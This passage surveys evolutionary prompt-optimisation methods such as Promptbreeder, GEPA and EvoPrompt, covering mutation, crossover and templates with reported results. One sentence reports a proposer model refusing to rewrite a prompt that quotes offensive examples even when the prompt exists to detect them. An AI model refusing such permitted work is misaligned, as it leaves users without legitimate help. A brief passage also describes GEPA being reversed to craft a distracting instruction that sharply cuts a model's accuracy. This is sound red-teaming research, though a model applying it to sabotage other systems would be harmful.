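Rewording alone seems to do little for recent models. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rephrase a prompt over ten rounds without changing its meaning. They found no significant gain on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, or arithmetic with invented operators. Asking the model to improve the prompt, again with no other information, raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. Xu and colleagues gained several points from rewording in 2022, but older models may have been more sensitive to exact wording. Melcer and colleagues describe back-translation,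 which researchers were using to vary prompts by 2020, as archaic.

An instruction to change a text's style can also change its meaning. One operator in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) tells the proposer to preserve the content, yet it turned a question about "a lot of restrictions" on Instagram posts into one about "extremely harsh restrictions". *GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert–Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) uses eight rewriting instructions, such as assigning a role, adding a backstory or making the prompt more concise. On a hate-speech classification task, assigning a role and making the prompt more concise were fairly reliable, but changing the prompt's structure and splitting the task into steps produced offspring that scored worse than their parents on average.

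Lamarckian mutation is named after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, and here the acquired trait is a correct answer. Fernando and colleagues give the proposer worked answers that ended correctly, say that a friend wrote them by following an instruction, and ask what the instruction was. For the office prompt, the proposer would see some emails with good one-sentence summaries. If those summaries all mention deadlines, the reconstructed instruction may do so too. The program checks only the final answers, so the working may be inconsistent. In the paper's example, one answer counted as correct gives option A partway through and then ends on B.

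OPRO (2023) shows the proposer earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. An operator that reads several parents is strictly a crossover, but Fernando and colleagues class their own list-based operators as mutations. The scores show which prompts did well but not why, which can leave the search stuck. In one experiment in *MAGE* (2026), OPRO never improved on the accuracy of its starting prompt. Zhuravlev and colleagues have the proposer compare two parents with different scores, write hints about what might explain the difference, and keep a running summary of hints from earlier rounds. They warn that weaker models write less relevant hints.

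Feedback-driven revision uses the target's mistakes to guide edits. ProTeGi (2023) runs a prompt on examples, groups the errors, has a model criticise the prompt based on those errors, and edits the prompt to address the criticism.

### Promptbreeder

Most searches use mutation instructions that a person wrote in advance. *Promptbreeder* evolves the instructions too. Each member of its population holds two task-prompts, which the target applies one after the other, and a mutation-prompt for changing them. To create the first generation, the proposer combines the task description with a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". The program then draws two members at random, compares their accuracy on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A typical run has 50 members and lasts 20 to 30 generations.

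For each mutation, the program picks one of nine operators with equal probability. They fall into five classes:

1. Direct mutation rewrites the current prompt, or ignores it and takes the first item of "A list of 100 hints" for the task.
2. List-based mutation continues a list of prompts. The list may hold the current population in random order, the population ranked by fitness, or the best prompts from earlier in the member's line of descent.
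3. Hypermutation changes the mutation-prompt and then applies the new version to the task-prompt. The proposer either improves the old mutation-prompt or writes a new one from the task description and a thinking style.
4. Lamarckian mutation reconstructs a prompt from correct answers.
5. The last class contains a crossover and an operator that replaces the worked examples shown to the target.

Hypermutation applies the same formula to the mutation-prompt itself: M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is the fixed instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". This instruction was also the most successful mutation-prompt in one run on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. It produced a better task-prompt 24% of the time, compared with 3.4% for "A list of 100 hints".

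Fernando and colleagues also report how often each operator produced an offspring fitter than its parent on GSM8K.

| Operator | Offspring fitter than parent |
|---|---|
| Hypermutation, new mutation-prompt | 42% |
| List of past best prompts | 26% |
| Hypermutation, improved mutation-prompt | 23% |
| List ranked by fitness | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| List in random order | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

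Some of these successes must be luck. With 100 random questions and a true accuracy of 80%, each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so an offspring no better than its parent will often score higher. The rates also don't measure the size of the improvement.

In the ablations, however, removing one component at a time nearly always slowed progress on the maths datasets. These runs used a smaller population of 10, with 200 evaluations each. The varied rewriting of the task description at the start mattered most. The one exception was that starting with randomly drawn mutation-prompts did harm on GSM8K.

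Lamarckian mutation has the lowest success rate in the table, but it was the most valuable operator when the task description contained almost no information. When the researchers replaced the description of a hate-speech classification task with "Solve the Problem", the full system still reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 64.6% without Lamarckian mutation. Correct answers were the only good evidence of what the task was, and the other operators mostly rewrote the uninformative description. An operator's success rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether another task needs it.

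On GSM8K, *Promptbreeder* scored 83.9% with the language model PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. In the best pair of prompts, the first was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second was empty.

### GEPA's reflective mutation

*GEPA* gives the proposer much more to read. It evolves systems that may contain several prompts, such as one for searching and another for answering. One mutation works as follows:

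1. The program runs the parent on a small random batch of training tasks.
2. It collects two records. The execution trace holds the system's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The evaluation trace holds any text the scorer produced on the way to a number, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
3. It selects one of the system's prompts, taking each in turn, and sends it to the proposer with the traces, scores and feedback. The proposer diagnoses the problems and rewrites that prompt only.
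4. It runs the offspring on the same batch and discards it unless the average score rises. A surviving offspring goes through the full validation set and becomes a possible parent.

A separate merge step crosses candidates. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The rewrites can be large. In one question-answering system that searches for documents twice, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line naming the input and output fields. The evolved prompt fills most of a page. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed and gives an example: if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Paraphrasing the original line would be very unlikely to produce this advice.

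Across six benchmarks, *GEPA* raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The main baseline, GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. It reached 48.9 with Qwen3 8B after 24,000 rollouts per benchmark (a rollout is one run of the system on one task), while *GEPA* was limited to between 1,839 and 7,051, depending on the benchmark. GRPO did better on AIME, a mathematics competition, scoring 38% to *GEPA*'s 32%. *GEPA* uses most of its rollouts for validation, and the proposer learned from only 79 to 737 training rollouts before the search reached its best result.

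The same operator searches for failures when the score is reversed. It evolved an instruction that scattered harmless trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, among the formatting rules for AIME questions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

A replication on newer models found gains on one task and none on another. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, neither model improved, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt. The original paper reported a 20-point gain on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, but its system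 had to find the documents. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the documents, and their one-line prompts already scored above 81 out of 100, which left less room for improvement.

They also show why a small validation gain means little. If a search tests k candidates and keeps the best, it will show some gain even when none of them is truly better than the starting prompt. The expected size of this false gain is roughly (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k), where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences from the starting prompt. DeepSeek's HotpotQA run had σ = 0.181, n = 100 and k = 9, which gives 3.8 points. The observed gain was only 1.3 points, and it disappeared on new questions. For the mathematics run, the formula gives 3.4 points, and the observed gain of 6.0 points persisted on new questions.

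### Do textual "gradients" behave like gradients?

Several feedback-driven methods, including ProTeGi and the later TextGrad, call the feedback a "textual gradient". In a neural network, the gradient shows how each weight should change to reduce the error, and the chain rule carries this information back from the output through the layers. In the textual version, a language model responds to three successive requests. It first describes how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, then describes how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally rewrites the prompt accordingly.

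Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of their three tests. If the analogy held, the wrong answers would have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction. Leaving the answers out significantly reduced accuracy only on the liar puzzles. A single request for a better prompt usually worked about as well as the three-step chain. When they trained for 100 steps on 30 examples, the prompts didn't overfit the correct answers or learn the wrong ones.

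These experiments could reliably detect only large effects. Even with 30 runs per setting, they had about a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, so they may have missed moderate harm from wrong answers. Still, a method that truly followed gradients should have performed much worse with wrong answers.

Melcer and colleagues suggest that the gains come mostly from general advice about the task, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to finish. The successful mathematics run for DeepSeek is consistent with this explanation. Its first accepted rewrite added instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and the second added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about mathematical topics. A proposer can work out most of this advice from the questions and the model's replies, even if the answer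 key is wrong.

Some gains come from exploiting how often each answer occurs, which the paper calls prevalence hacking. In the liar puzzles, "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the target gave it far too often. In one run, a second language model, acting as critic, wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake. The feedback then included the false claim that these puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy still rose because most of the target's "unknown" answers had been wrong.

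The number of variants generated per step also matters. On the same puzzles, generating five variants and keeping the best only if it beat the current prompt worked significantly better than accepting every rewrite. Generating one variant and applying the same test was not significantly better. The benefit there came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, rather than from rejecting bad ones.

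Feedback-driven revision still beat the plain request to improve the prompt in two of the three tests. *STEVE* (2026) found that a single rewrite based on failed examples helped much more than one based on correct examples, and that training only on correct examples left the prompt worse than at the start. But repeated rounds on hard examples alone also lowered accuracy.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares nine strategies for choosing what evidence to show the proposer and which offspring to keep. Showing the proposer only failures raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 points across five datasets, compared with 1.4 points when it saw no examples. Most of the 8.0-point gain came from one mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 1.5 points. On those four, proposals written without examples gained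 2.5 points when the program tested five at a time and kept the best. Each strategy was run once per dataset, so a one-point difference is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Melcer and colleagues' conclusion that testing several proposals can matter as much as what the proposer reads.

Evolved prompts can still overfit. *MAGE* reports an experiment with 30 training examples in which the starting prompt scored 62.4% on new questions and *GEPA*'s evolved prompts scored 34.0%. The paper attributes the drop to clusters of similar failures, which steered the proposer towards a narrow strategy. A single bad generalisation can ruin a prompt, even though textual feedback may not accumulate step by step as a gradient does.

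### Advantages and costs

The strongest reason to use a language model is that it can add knowledge while keeping the text fluent. This matters most when the parent is bad, since a synonym swap would preserve a misleading instruction. *ESPO* (2026) started every method from a deliberately misleading prompt, which averaged 31.1% accuracy. Adding worked examples to the prompt gave 29.7%, and COPRO, an optimiser that does not reflect on errors, reached 50.9%. *GEPA* reached 70.9%, and the paper's own reflective method reached 74.7%.

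The advantage depends on which model writes the prompts. When Sécheresse and colleagues changed only that model, the reasoning model QwQ-32B raised the validation score from 0.28 to 0.70, while GPT-4o-mini stalled at about 0.45 to 0.50. QwQ's prompts levelled off at about 0.55 on the test set, so part of its lead came from overfitting.

Testing the offspring usually takes far more model calls than writing them. Sécheresse and colleagues test 50 prompts on 50 examples in each generation, which takes 2,500 calls, or 25,000 over ten generations. Writing 50 prompts can take as few as 50 calls. *Promptbreeder* typically runs 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations of 100 questions each. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduces testing by running 20 full validations where *GEPA* runs 30, and its variants had the best results in seven of ten comparisons.

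Long prompts also add tokens every time someone uses them. The evolved mathematics prompt for Qwen raised the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. Answers became shorter, but total token use per answer still rose by 63%, as Giummarra and colleagues report.

Some calls produce nothing usable. A proposer may refuse to rewrite a prompt that quotes offensive examples, even if the prompt's purpose is to detect them, and a program that doesn't check for refusals would store the refusal as an offspring. The proposer may also surround the new prompt with commentary. Zhou and Cheng's program discards replies from which it cannot extract a prompt.

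Proposers also have biases. Fernando and colleagues found that theirs ignored the fitness values in a list of prompts, copied existing entries, and favoured entries near the end. They therefore put the best prompts last but told the model that the list ran from best to worst, which seemed to make the offspring more varied. *GEPA*'s proposer tends to add rules without removing old ones. On a tweet-classification task in *ESPO*, *GEPA*'s prompt was 1.7 times as long as the competing one and scored 6 points lower. When Fernando and colleagues fed a model's output straight back to it with no other context, the text either drifted off course or got stuck in an attractor, though higher temperatures made escape more likely.

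## How can two texts be crossed, and does it help?

Mutation improves prompts along one line of descent at a time. Suppose one office prompt has gained a good rule about length and another a good rule about content. Mutation alone would have to produce one of the rules a second time to get both into one prompt, whereas crossover can combine them in a single offspring. Crossover is harder for texts than for bit strings, because texts have no fixed positions at which to exchange parts.

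### Four crossovers of the office prompts

The table gives one possible offspring from each of four crossovers of two prompts. The summary prompt is "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager", and the decisions prompt is "List the decisions in this message. Leave out greetings."

| Crossover | Offspring | From the summary prompt | From the decisions prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at one point | List the decisions in one sentence for a busy manager | Length, reader | Task |
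| Exchange of sentences | Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager. Leave out greetings. | Task, length, reader | Rule about greetings |
| Pairing by similarity | List the decisions in this message. | Only the lack of a rule about greetings | Task |
| Fusion by a language model | Tell a busy manager in one sentence what this email decided. Skip the greetings. | Length, reader | Task, rule about greetings |

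One-point crossover joins the start of one parent to the end of the other. The cut in the table, after the third word, works only because both parents happen to have "in" as their fourth word. Moving the cut two words to the right gives "List the decisions in this sentence for a busy manager", which is grammatical but refers the target model to the wrong text. The original cut also produces a second offspring, "Summarise this email in this message. Leave out greetings.", which is no better.

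Swapping whole sentences keeps each sentence intact, but the offspring can end up with two tasks or none. The good offspring in the table comes from swapping the summary prompt's only sentence with the first sentence of the decisions prompt. Swapping it with the second sentence gives one offspring with two tasks ("List the decisions in this message. Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager.") and one with no task ("Leave out greetings.").

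Embedding similarity can reduce this problem by matching sentences with similar roles. The program pairs the most similar sentences of the two parents and keeps one from each pair at random. It then keeps or drops each unpaired sentence with equal probability. Here the two task sentences would probably form a pair, so every offspring would have exactly one task. Two of the four equally likely offspring are copies of the parents. The method fails when two sentences share a topic but not a role, such as "Summarise this email" and "Ignore the email signature". It also cannot separate demands within a sentence, so it could not produce the first offspring in the table.

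Fusion gives both parents to a language model with an instruction to combine them. Its failures are harder to notice because the result usually reads well. The model may drop a demand, follow mainly one parent, or add something found in neither, such as a request for deadlines. It may also combine demands that conflict, such as including every decision in an email and using only one sentence, which is hard when the email contains eight decisions.

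*GenDLN* (Chouayfati, Herbster and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model even for the classical cuts. Its five crossovers are single-point, two-point, token-level, phrase swapping and semantic blending, and the model returns two offspring each time. Because the crossover's name is only part of an instruction, a model asked for a single-point cut may also reword the text where the two parts meet. Chouayfati and colleagues note that results vary with the model and temperature.

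### What should offspring inherit?

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Nicholas Radcliffe set out general requirements for crossover. Offspring should keep every feature that their parents share and take each remaining feature from one parent or the other. For example, the bit strings 1100 and 1010 agree on their first and last bits, so their offspring must have the form 1\_\_0. Crossover should also be able to produce any compatible combination of the parents' features. Exchanging sentences cannot do this when two features are in the same sentence.

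Alberto Moraglio later gave a geometric version, in which offspring must lie between their parents under some distance d. A text x lies between parents a and b if d(a, x) + d(x, b) = d(a, b). The two parents above are two flips apart, and the string 1110 is one flip from each, so it lies between them.

Under edit distance, this requirement does little to separate good texts from bad ones. The two office prompts are nine word edits apart. The one-point offspring in the table is three edits from the summary prompt and six from the decisions prompt, so it lies exactly between them. The faulty version with "in this sentence" also lies between them, at distances of four and five. The fused offspring is arguably the best prompt of the four, but it is 11 edits from each parent, a total of 22, so it fails the requirement.

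The fused offspring does meet Radcliffe's requirements if the features are demands rather than words. The demand for a shortened version of one message is in both parents and in the offspring, and each of the offspring's other demands comes from one parent. But the operator doesn't guarantee this, and the next run may add or lose a demand, so a program would have to check each offspring. Embeddings allow only a rough check, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a text will almost never lie exactly between two others. The program can only measure how much longer the path from one parent to the other becomes when it passes through the offspring.

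One possible advantage of literal splicing over fusion is that it can produce texts a model would hardly ever write. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, splice together steps from different attempts at a reasoning problem. Under certain assumptions about how tokens depend on one another, a text sampled in the ordinary way almost always has a log-probability close to the expected value, and the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially with length. A text spliced from two independent samples can fall outside this range. This doesn't make it correct, so the method needs a separate scoring step to find the few splices that help.

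### Language Model Crossover

Meyerson and colleagues cross texts by having a language model continue a list of several parents, with no instruction to combine them. Their program lists the parents one per line in random order, splits the model's continuation into lines, and keeps the valid ones as offspring. This works because a model trained to predict the next token tends to continue patterns, in this case whatever the parents have in common.

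The first experiment tested whether offspring resemble their parents, using six-bit strings written as text. Three parents were enough for a small model to produce mostly valid strings, and the valid share approached 100% as the number of parents grew. Variety peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied one of them exactly. When every parent differed from 111111 by at most one bit, the offspring were significantly closer to that string than to 000000, and the reverse held for parents near 000000.

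The method resembles an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which fits a probability distribution to good candidates and samples new ones from it. In the simplest version for bit strings, if 70% of the parents have a 1 in the third position, each offspring has a 1 there with probability 0.7. Meyerson and colleagues found that the probabilities a language model gave to each bit matched the parents' frequencies more closely as the number of parents grew. A feature shared by every parent is therefore likely to survive, but the model may still change it when there are only a few parents.

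Classical crossover was more reliable than Language Model Crossover at evolving a bit string of ten 1s from a population of ten. One-point crossover with occasional bit flips succeeded in all 20 runs, and Language Model Crossover succeeded in 16, although its populations had a higher average fitness.

The other experiments used richer texts:

- **Sentences.** The search rewrote three gloomy quotations to sound positive while staying as close as possible to the originals. It did better than drawing the same number of offspring, 2,500, from the three original quotations alone. Some results were repetitive or broke off mid-sentence.
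- **Image prompts.** The goal was to make a generated picture as red, green or blue as possible. Language Model Crossover clearly beat one-point crossover when the list of parents had a header describing the goal. Without the header, the two were statistically similar.
- **Formulas.** The search fitted mathematical expressions to data about as well as a standard tool, but only with a model trained on scientific papers.
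- **Programs.** The search evolved short Python programs that build walking robots. Going from one parent to three generally gave more varied and better robots.

The image experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from telling the model what to aim for, and a mutation instruction can do that just as well. One-point crossover was also unusually hard to beat in that experiment, because image models tolerate garbled prompts. The comparison in the sentence experiment shows that repeated selection helps, but not that having several parents does.

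The robot experiment compares one parent with several, but extra parents also give the model more examples of a valid program. When the researchers left out the opening line of the new program, a single parent produced no valid offspring. Some of the gain from a second and third parent may therefore have come from clearer examples of the format rather than from combining designs.

### EvoPrompt's genetic and differential variants

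*EvoPrompt* has a genetic version and a version that adapts differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. Both use a language model to fuse texts. For each candidate x, standard differential evolution picks three others, a, b and c, and computes y = a + F(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. It then builds the offspring by taking each entry from either x or y.

Suppose b = (5, 2, 7), c = (5, 4, 7) and F = 0.5. The scaled difference is (0, −1, 0), so adding it to a changes only the second entry. Where b and c agree, a stays as it was. Guo and colleagues carry this idea over to prompts in four steps:

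1. The proposer finds the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ.
2. It mutates those parts only.
3. It works some of the mutated parts into the best prompt in the current population.
4. It crosses the result with the prompt whose turn it is, and the offspring replaces that prompt if it scores higher.

If the office prompts are the random pair, the first step might pick out "for a busy manager", and the second might change it to "for someone with two minutes to read". The reasoning behind these two steps is close to Radcliffe's, in that a phrase shared by two surviving prompts may be part of why they survived.

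The differential version did slightly better overall. On seven classification datasets with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, it averaged 77.05% accuracy, compared with 76.25% for the genetic version and 71.07% for hand-written prompts. Almost all of its lead over the genetic version came from one dataset, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The differential version scored 75.55% there and the genetic version 70.55%. On the other six datasets, the average gap was 0.1 points. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, the differential version gained 3.5 points on average over a standard prompt and the genetic version gained 2.5, but those figures come from one run each.

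Protecting the shared parts seemed to matter. When Guo and colleagues let the proposer mutate the two prompts freely, accuracy on the subjectivity dataset fell from 75.55% to 69.87%, and the score on a text-simplification task fell from 46.21 to 45.73. Replacing the best prompt in the third step with a random one lowered accuracy on the subjectivity dataset to 69.82%. Each change brought the differential version down to about the level of the genetic one. These tests compare ways of crossing prompts, but none removes crossover altogether.

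### Crossing prompts that solve different problems

Crossover can help most when the parents are good at different things. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) use this idea to guide how they combine prompts in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Their method trains a model's weights by reinforcement learning and simultaneously evolves its system prompts, which are lists of short principles for solving problems.

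Crossover needs no extra tests because the training runs already provide each prompt's score on each problem. Suppose the summary prompt scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 on three emails, and the decisions prompt scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The summary prompt has the higher total, so it becomes the base. The decisions prompt scores higher only on the third email, which might be a long thread. A language model then considers which principles might explain each prompt's wins and edits the base accordingly, for instance by adding a request to list decisions when the email is a long thread.

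A win on one problem is weak evidence that a prompt is better, because each score is an average over only five attempts. Two prompts that each solve a problem half the time will still get different scores on it about 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore tell the model to judge whether a principle explains a win before copying it.

The reasoning search by Xu, Qi and colleagues chooses which parents to cross based on how well their strengths complement each other. The program splits a problem into sub-goals and credits each pair of candidates with every sub-goal that at least one of them meets. If one candidate meets only the first of two sub-goals and another meets only the second, the pair gets full credit for both. The pair still scores below a complete solution, because part of the score depends on solving the whole problem and neither candidate does. Two candidates that both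 meet only the first sub-goal get credit for just that one, so the program is less likely to cross them.

### What happens when a search does without crossover?

Removing crossover from the system-prompt search made little difference. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 51.6% with mutation alone and 52.7% with crossover added. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, it was 45.1% with mutation alone and 44.5% with crossover added. Reinforcement learning without prompt evolution reached 50.0% and 38.8% on the same two sets. Crossover ran in only a fifth of the training rounds, so heavier use remains untested. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to evolutionary search as a whole rather than to either operator.

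*GEPA* offers a cleaner test because its merge step is optional. Merging crosses systems of several prompts by selecting whole prompts. It compares each prompt in two candidates with the version in their common ancestor. If only one candidate has changed a prompt, the offspring gets the changed version. If both have changed it in different ways, the offspring gets the higher-scoring candidate's version. So if one candidate has improved the search prompt and the other the answer prompt, the offspring gets both improvements. If each prompt counts as one feature, merging meets both of Radcliffe's main requirements exactly.

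Merging raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered that of Qwen3 8B from 54.9 to 52.4. Scores on some individual benchmarks changed more, in both directions. For GPT-4.1 Mini, merging added 5 points on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and lowered the HotpotQA score by 3.3. Qwen3 8B's score fell by 10.4 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. *GEPA* attributes the losses to using the same schedule for both models, and suggests waiting to merge until the lines of descent differ enough.

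Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, tested that explanation on the same two models and five benchmarks. They allowed merging from the start, after three rounds without progress, or after a third of the budget was used. They also tried three rules for prompts that both parents had changed: keep the better parent's version, join the two versions end to end, or have a language model write a single version. For every model and benchmark, at least one of the nine combinations of timing and rule beat the search without merging.

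This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each combination ran only once and luck alone would produce most of these wins. If merging had no effect, at least one of the nine merging runs would still beat the single run without merging 90% of the time, and this would happen for all ten pairs of model and benchmark about 35% of the time. Noise could also explain the size of the gains. On HotpotQA, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 4 points. With that much noise, the best of nine equally good runs would average about 6 points above the baseline, and the largest gain in the whole comparison was 6.3. Zhao and colleagues also found that the best combination often changed when they repeated the runs.

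Score changes at individual steps favour mutation more clearly. On Qwen3 8B, the average reflective mutation raised the validation score about ten times as much as the average merge. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the average merge slightly lowered the score. The search accepts a merged candidate only if it beats both parents on a sample of validation examples, so many of the accepted merges were probably lucky on that sample. Merging might still help indirectly by giving later mutations a better starting point, which a step-by-step comparison would miss.

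Three of the 90 merging runs ended at least 20 points below the baseline, and the worst was 35.7 points below. In one, joining prompts end to end had probably made them too long for the smaller model, since it lengthened them by about 60% per merge. Zhao and colleagues attribute the other two to a mismatch between a well-developed prompt for one part of the system and a poorly developed one for another. The failed runs that they repeated on Qwen did not fail again, so these explanations are plausible but unproven.

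Good merges are hard to tell from bad ones by reading the prompts. A classifier given 16 features of the texts, including word overlap, similarity in meaning and a language model's ratings, scored at most 0.58 at predicting which merges the search would accept, where 0.5 is guessing. Zhao and colleagues then built a more cautious merge step that waits until progress stalls, skips weak parents, and prefers pairs that fail on different examples. None of its 29 runs collapsed, but its average effect ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 3.2, depending on the model and benchmark.

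### When is crossover provably necessary?

Experiments with noisy scores can miss a real benefit from crossover, so a proof is useful. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that crossover can be indispensable for problems they designed.

In their number-line model, where a candidate's fitness is its own value, crossover has no special role. It turns parents x and y into λ₁x + λ₂y plus random noise. If λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.9, two parents at 10 have offspring that average 9, and if the sum is 1.1, the offspring average 11. Let μ be the factor by which mutation multiplies its parent, and let σ_M and σ_R be the amounts of noise in mutation and crossover. Progress then depends on one quantity:

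α = min{1, (1 − μ)/σ_M, (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)/σ_R}

If α is positive, the best value after n calls is about √(2 ln n)/α. If α is zero, the best value grows linearly, and if α is negative, it grows exponentially. For example, when λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.9, the noise is 1 and no mutation does better, α is 0.1, so the best value is ten times what pure guessing would reach but still grows very slowly. Because α is a minimum, only the strongest operator affects it, and a good enough mutation makes crossover unnecessary.

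A second construction makes fresh generation, mutation and crossover all necessary. Candidates are points on a plane. Generation nearly always returns (0, 0) and occasionally (1, 0), crossover returns the midpoint of its parents, and mutation moves a point upwards. The only peak is at (1/2ᴿ, 1/2), where R is a whole number. For R = 3, a search must first keep generating until it gets (1, 0). It then crosses that point with (0, 0) to get (1/2, 0), and crosses each result with (0, 0) again to get (1/4, 0) and then (1/8, 0). Finally, it mutates that point upwards to the peak. Any strategy that gets within 10% of the best achievable value must, at least half the time, call each operator a substantial number of times. The proof works because each operator can move in a way that the others can't. A language model's operators have no such strict limits, since a single mutation could in principle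 write any text.

The third result concerns how many candidates a search must keep. The search looks for a secret string of n bits. Each candidate is a string with a label showing whether it shares an odd or even number of 1s with the secret. Crossover compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, if the secret is 101, the candidates 110 and 011 each share one 1 with it, and crossing them gives 101. This crossover breaks Radcliffe's first requirement, because both parents have a 1 in the middle and the offspring does not.

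If the search keeps at most w candidates at a time, the number of queries it needs grows as w + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ. Crossing w strings in every possible way gives at most 2ʷ of the 2ⁿ possible strings. A fresh random string therefore makes the secret reachable by crossing with probability at most 2ʷ/2ⁿ, so the search needs about 2ⁿ⁻ʷ fresh strings. For n = 20, it needs on the order of 20 queries with a pool of 20, 50 with a pool of 15, and 1,000 with a pool of 10. The candidates must also be independent, since 20 copies of one string are no more useful than one.

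It is tempting to read this as a case for large, varied populations of prompts, but prompt search differs from the secret-string problem in several ways:

- The score there is 1 for the secret and 0 for everything else. A prompt's accuracy usually gives partial credit, so even a small population can improve step by step.
- Crossing two true statements about the secret always gives another true statement. Fusing two good prompts can give a bad one.
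- The problem allows only fresh generation and crossover. A prompt search can also mutate, and a reflective mutation reads evidence about failures that is in neither parent.
- Scores in the theorems are exact, whereas a prompt's score on a hundred examples is uncertain by several points. A search may therefore discard the very candidate whose contribution it needs.

In the number-line model, an operator also improves a good candidate by the same factor as a poor one. This cannot hold for prompts as their accuracy approaches the maximum.

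Another difference is that the theorems count the work of producing candidates but not of scoring them, while in prompt search most of the model calls go into scoring. Keeping 20 prompts instead of 10 takes almost no extra storage, but the search has to test every new prompt before deciding whether to keep it.

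## How are templates and their parts mutated?

A template splits a prompt into a frame, which is the fixed wording, and named slots for the parts that vary. This gives prompts matching positions, which freely written texts lack, and lets the search program change each part by its own rule.

Many developers already write prompts as templates. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications built on language models. The most common components were the task, context, the output format and constraints. Some templates also had slots for a role, a workflow or worked examples.

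### Frames, slots and fields

The first office prompt, "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager", splits into three parts:

| Part | Current value | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, including the task | Summarise this email {format} for {audience} | For {audience}, condense this email {format} |
| Format | in one sentence | in three bullet points |
| Audience | a busy manager | a new colleague |

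With 5 frames, 20 audiences and 10 formats, the template gives 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 prompts from 35 parts. One more audience would add 50 prompts. Adding a slot with eight sets of worked examples instead would raise the total to 8,000.

The simplest mutation replaces one part with another from the same list. It can turn each of the 1,000 prompts into 4 + 19 + 9 = 32 others. If the operator picks among these with equal probability, it changes the audience 59% of the time because that list is the longest. If it first picks a part at random and then a new value, each part gets a third of the mutations.

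Slot values must also fit the grammar around them. "For a {audience}" works with "manager" but not with "accountant". Storing the article with the audience ("a manager", "an accountant") solves the problem in English, but in many languages several other words in the sentence would have to agree with the new value. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that *CheckList*, a template tool for testing language models, cannot handle such agreement.

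To mutate the frame, the program replaces each slot value with a marker and asks a language model to reword the rest. The program rejects the result unless every marker appears exactly once. This check catches lost slots but not changes in meaning. For example, "Summarise this email {format} about {audience}" passes because it keeps both markers, even though it describes a different task from the original.

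Rewriting without protection can break parts the scoring program depends on. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, ran OPRO on a hate-speech task with two permitted answers, "hateful" and "not hateful". Using Gemma2 9B, a small open model, OPRO changed these labels to "Positive" and "Negative". Accuracy fell from 83.0% to zero, and three more runs gave the same score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, OPRO reached 89.7%, slightly above the starting prompt, so protection probably matters most when the proposer is weak.

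A program can also protect whole segments that already work. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into role, context, tasks and output format. Given the five best and five worst results, a language model labels each segment strong or weak and writes five candidates that mostly change the weak ones. The method averaged 0.819 over five tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.828 with GPT-4o-mini, while the best of five other methods averaged 0.779 and 0.772. Dividing the prompt into segments may not explain the whole improvement, because the method also differs from the others in the evidence it uses and in choosing the smallest edit when scores tie.

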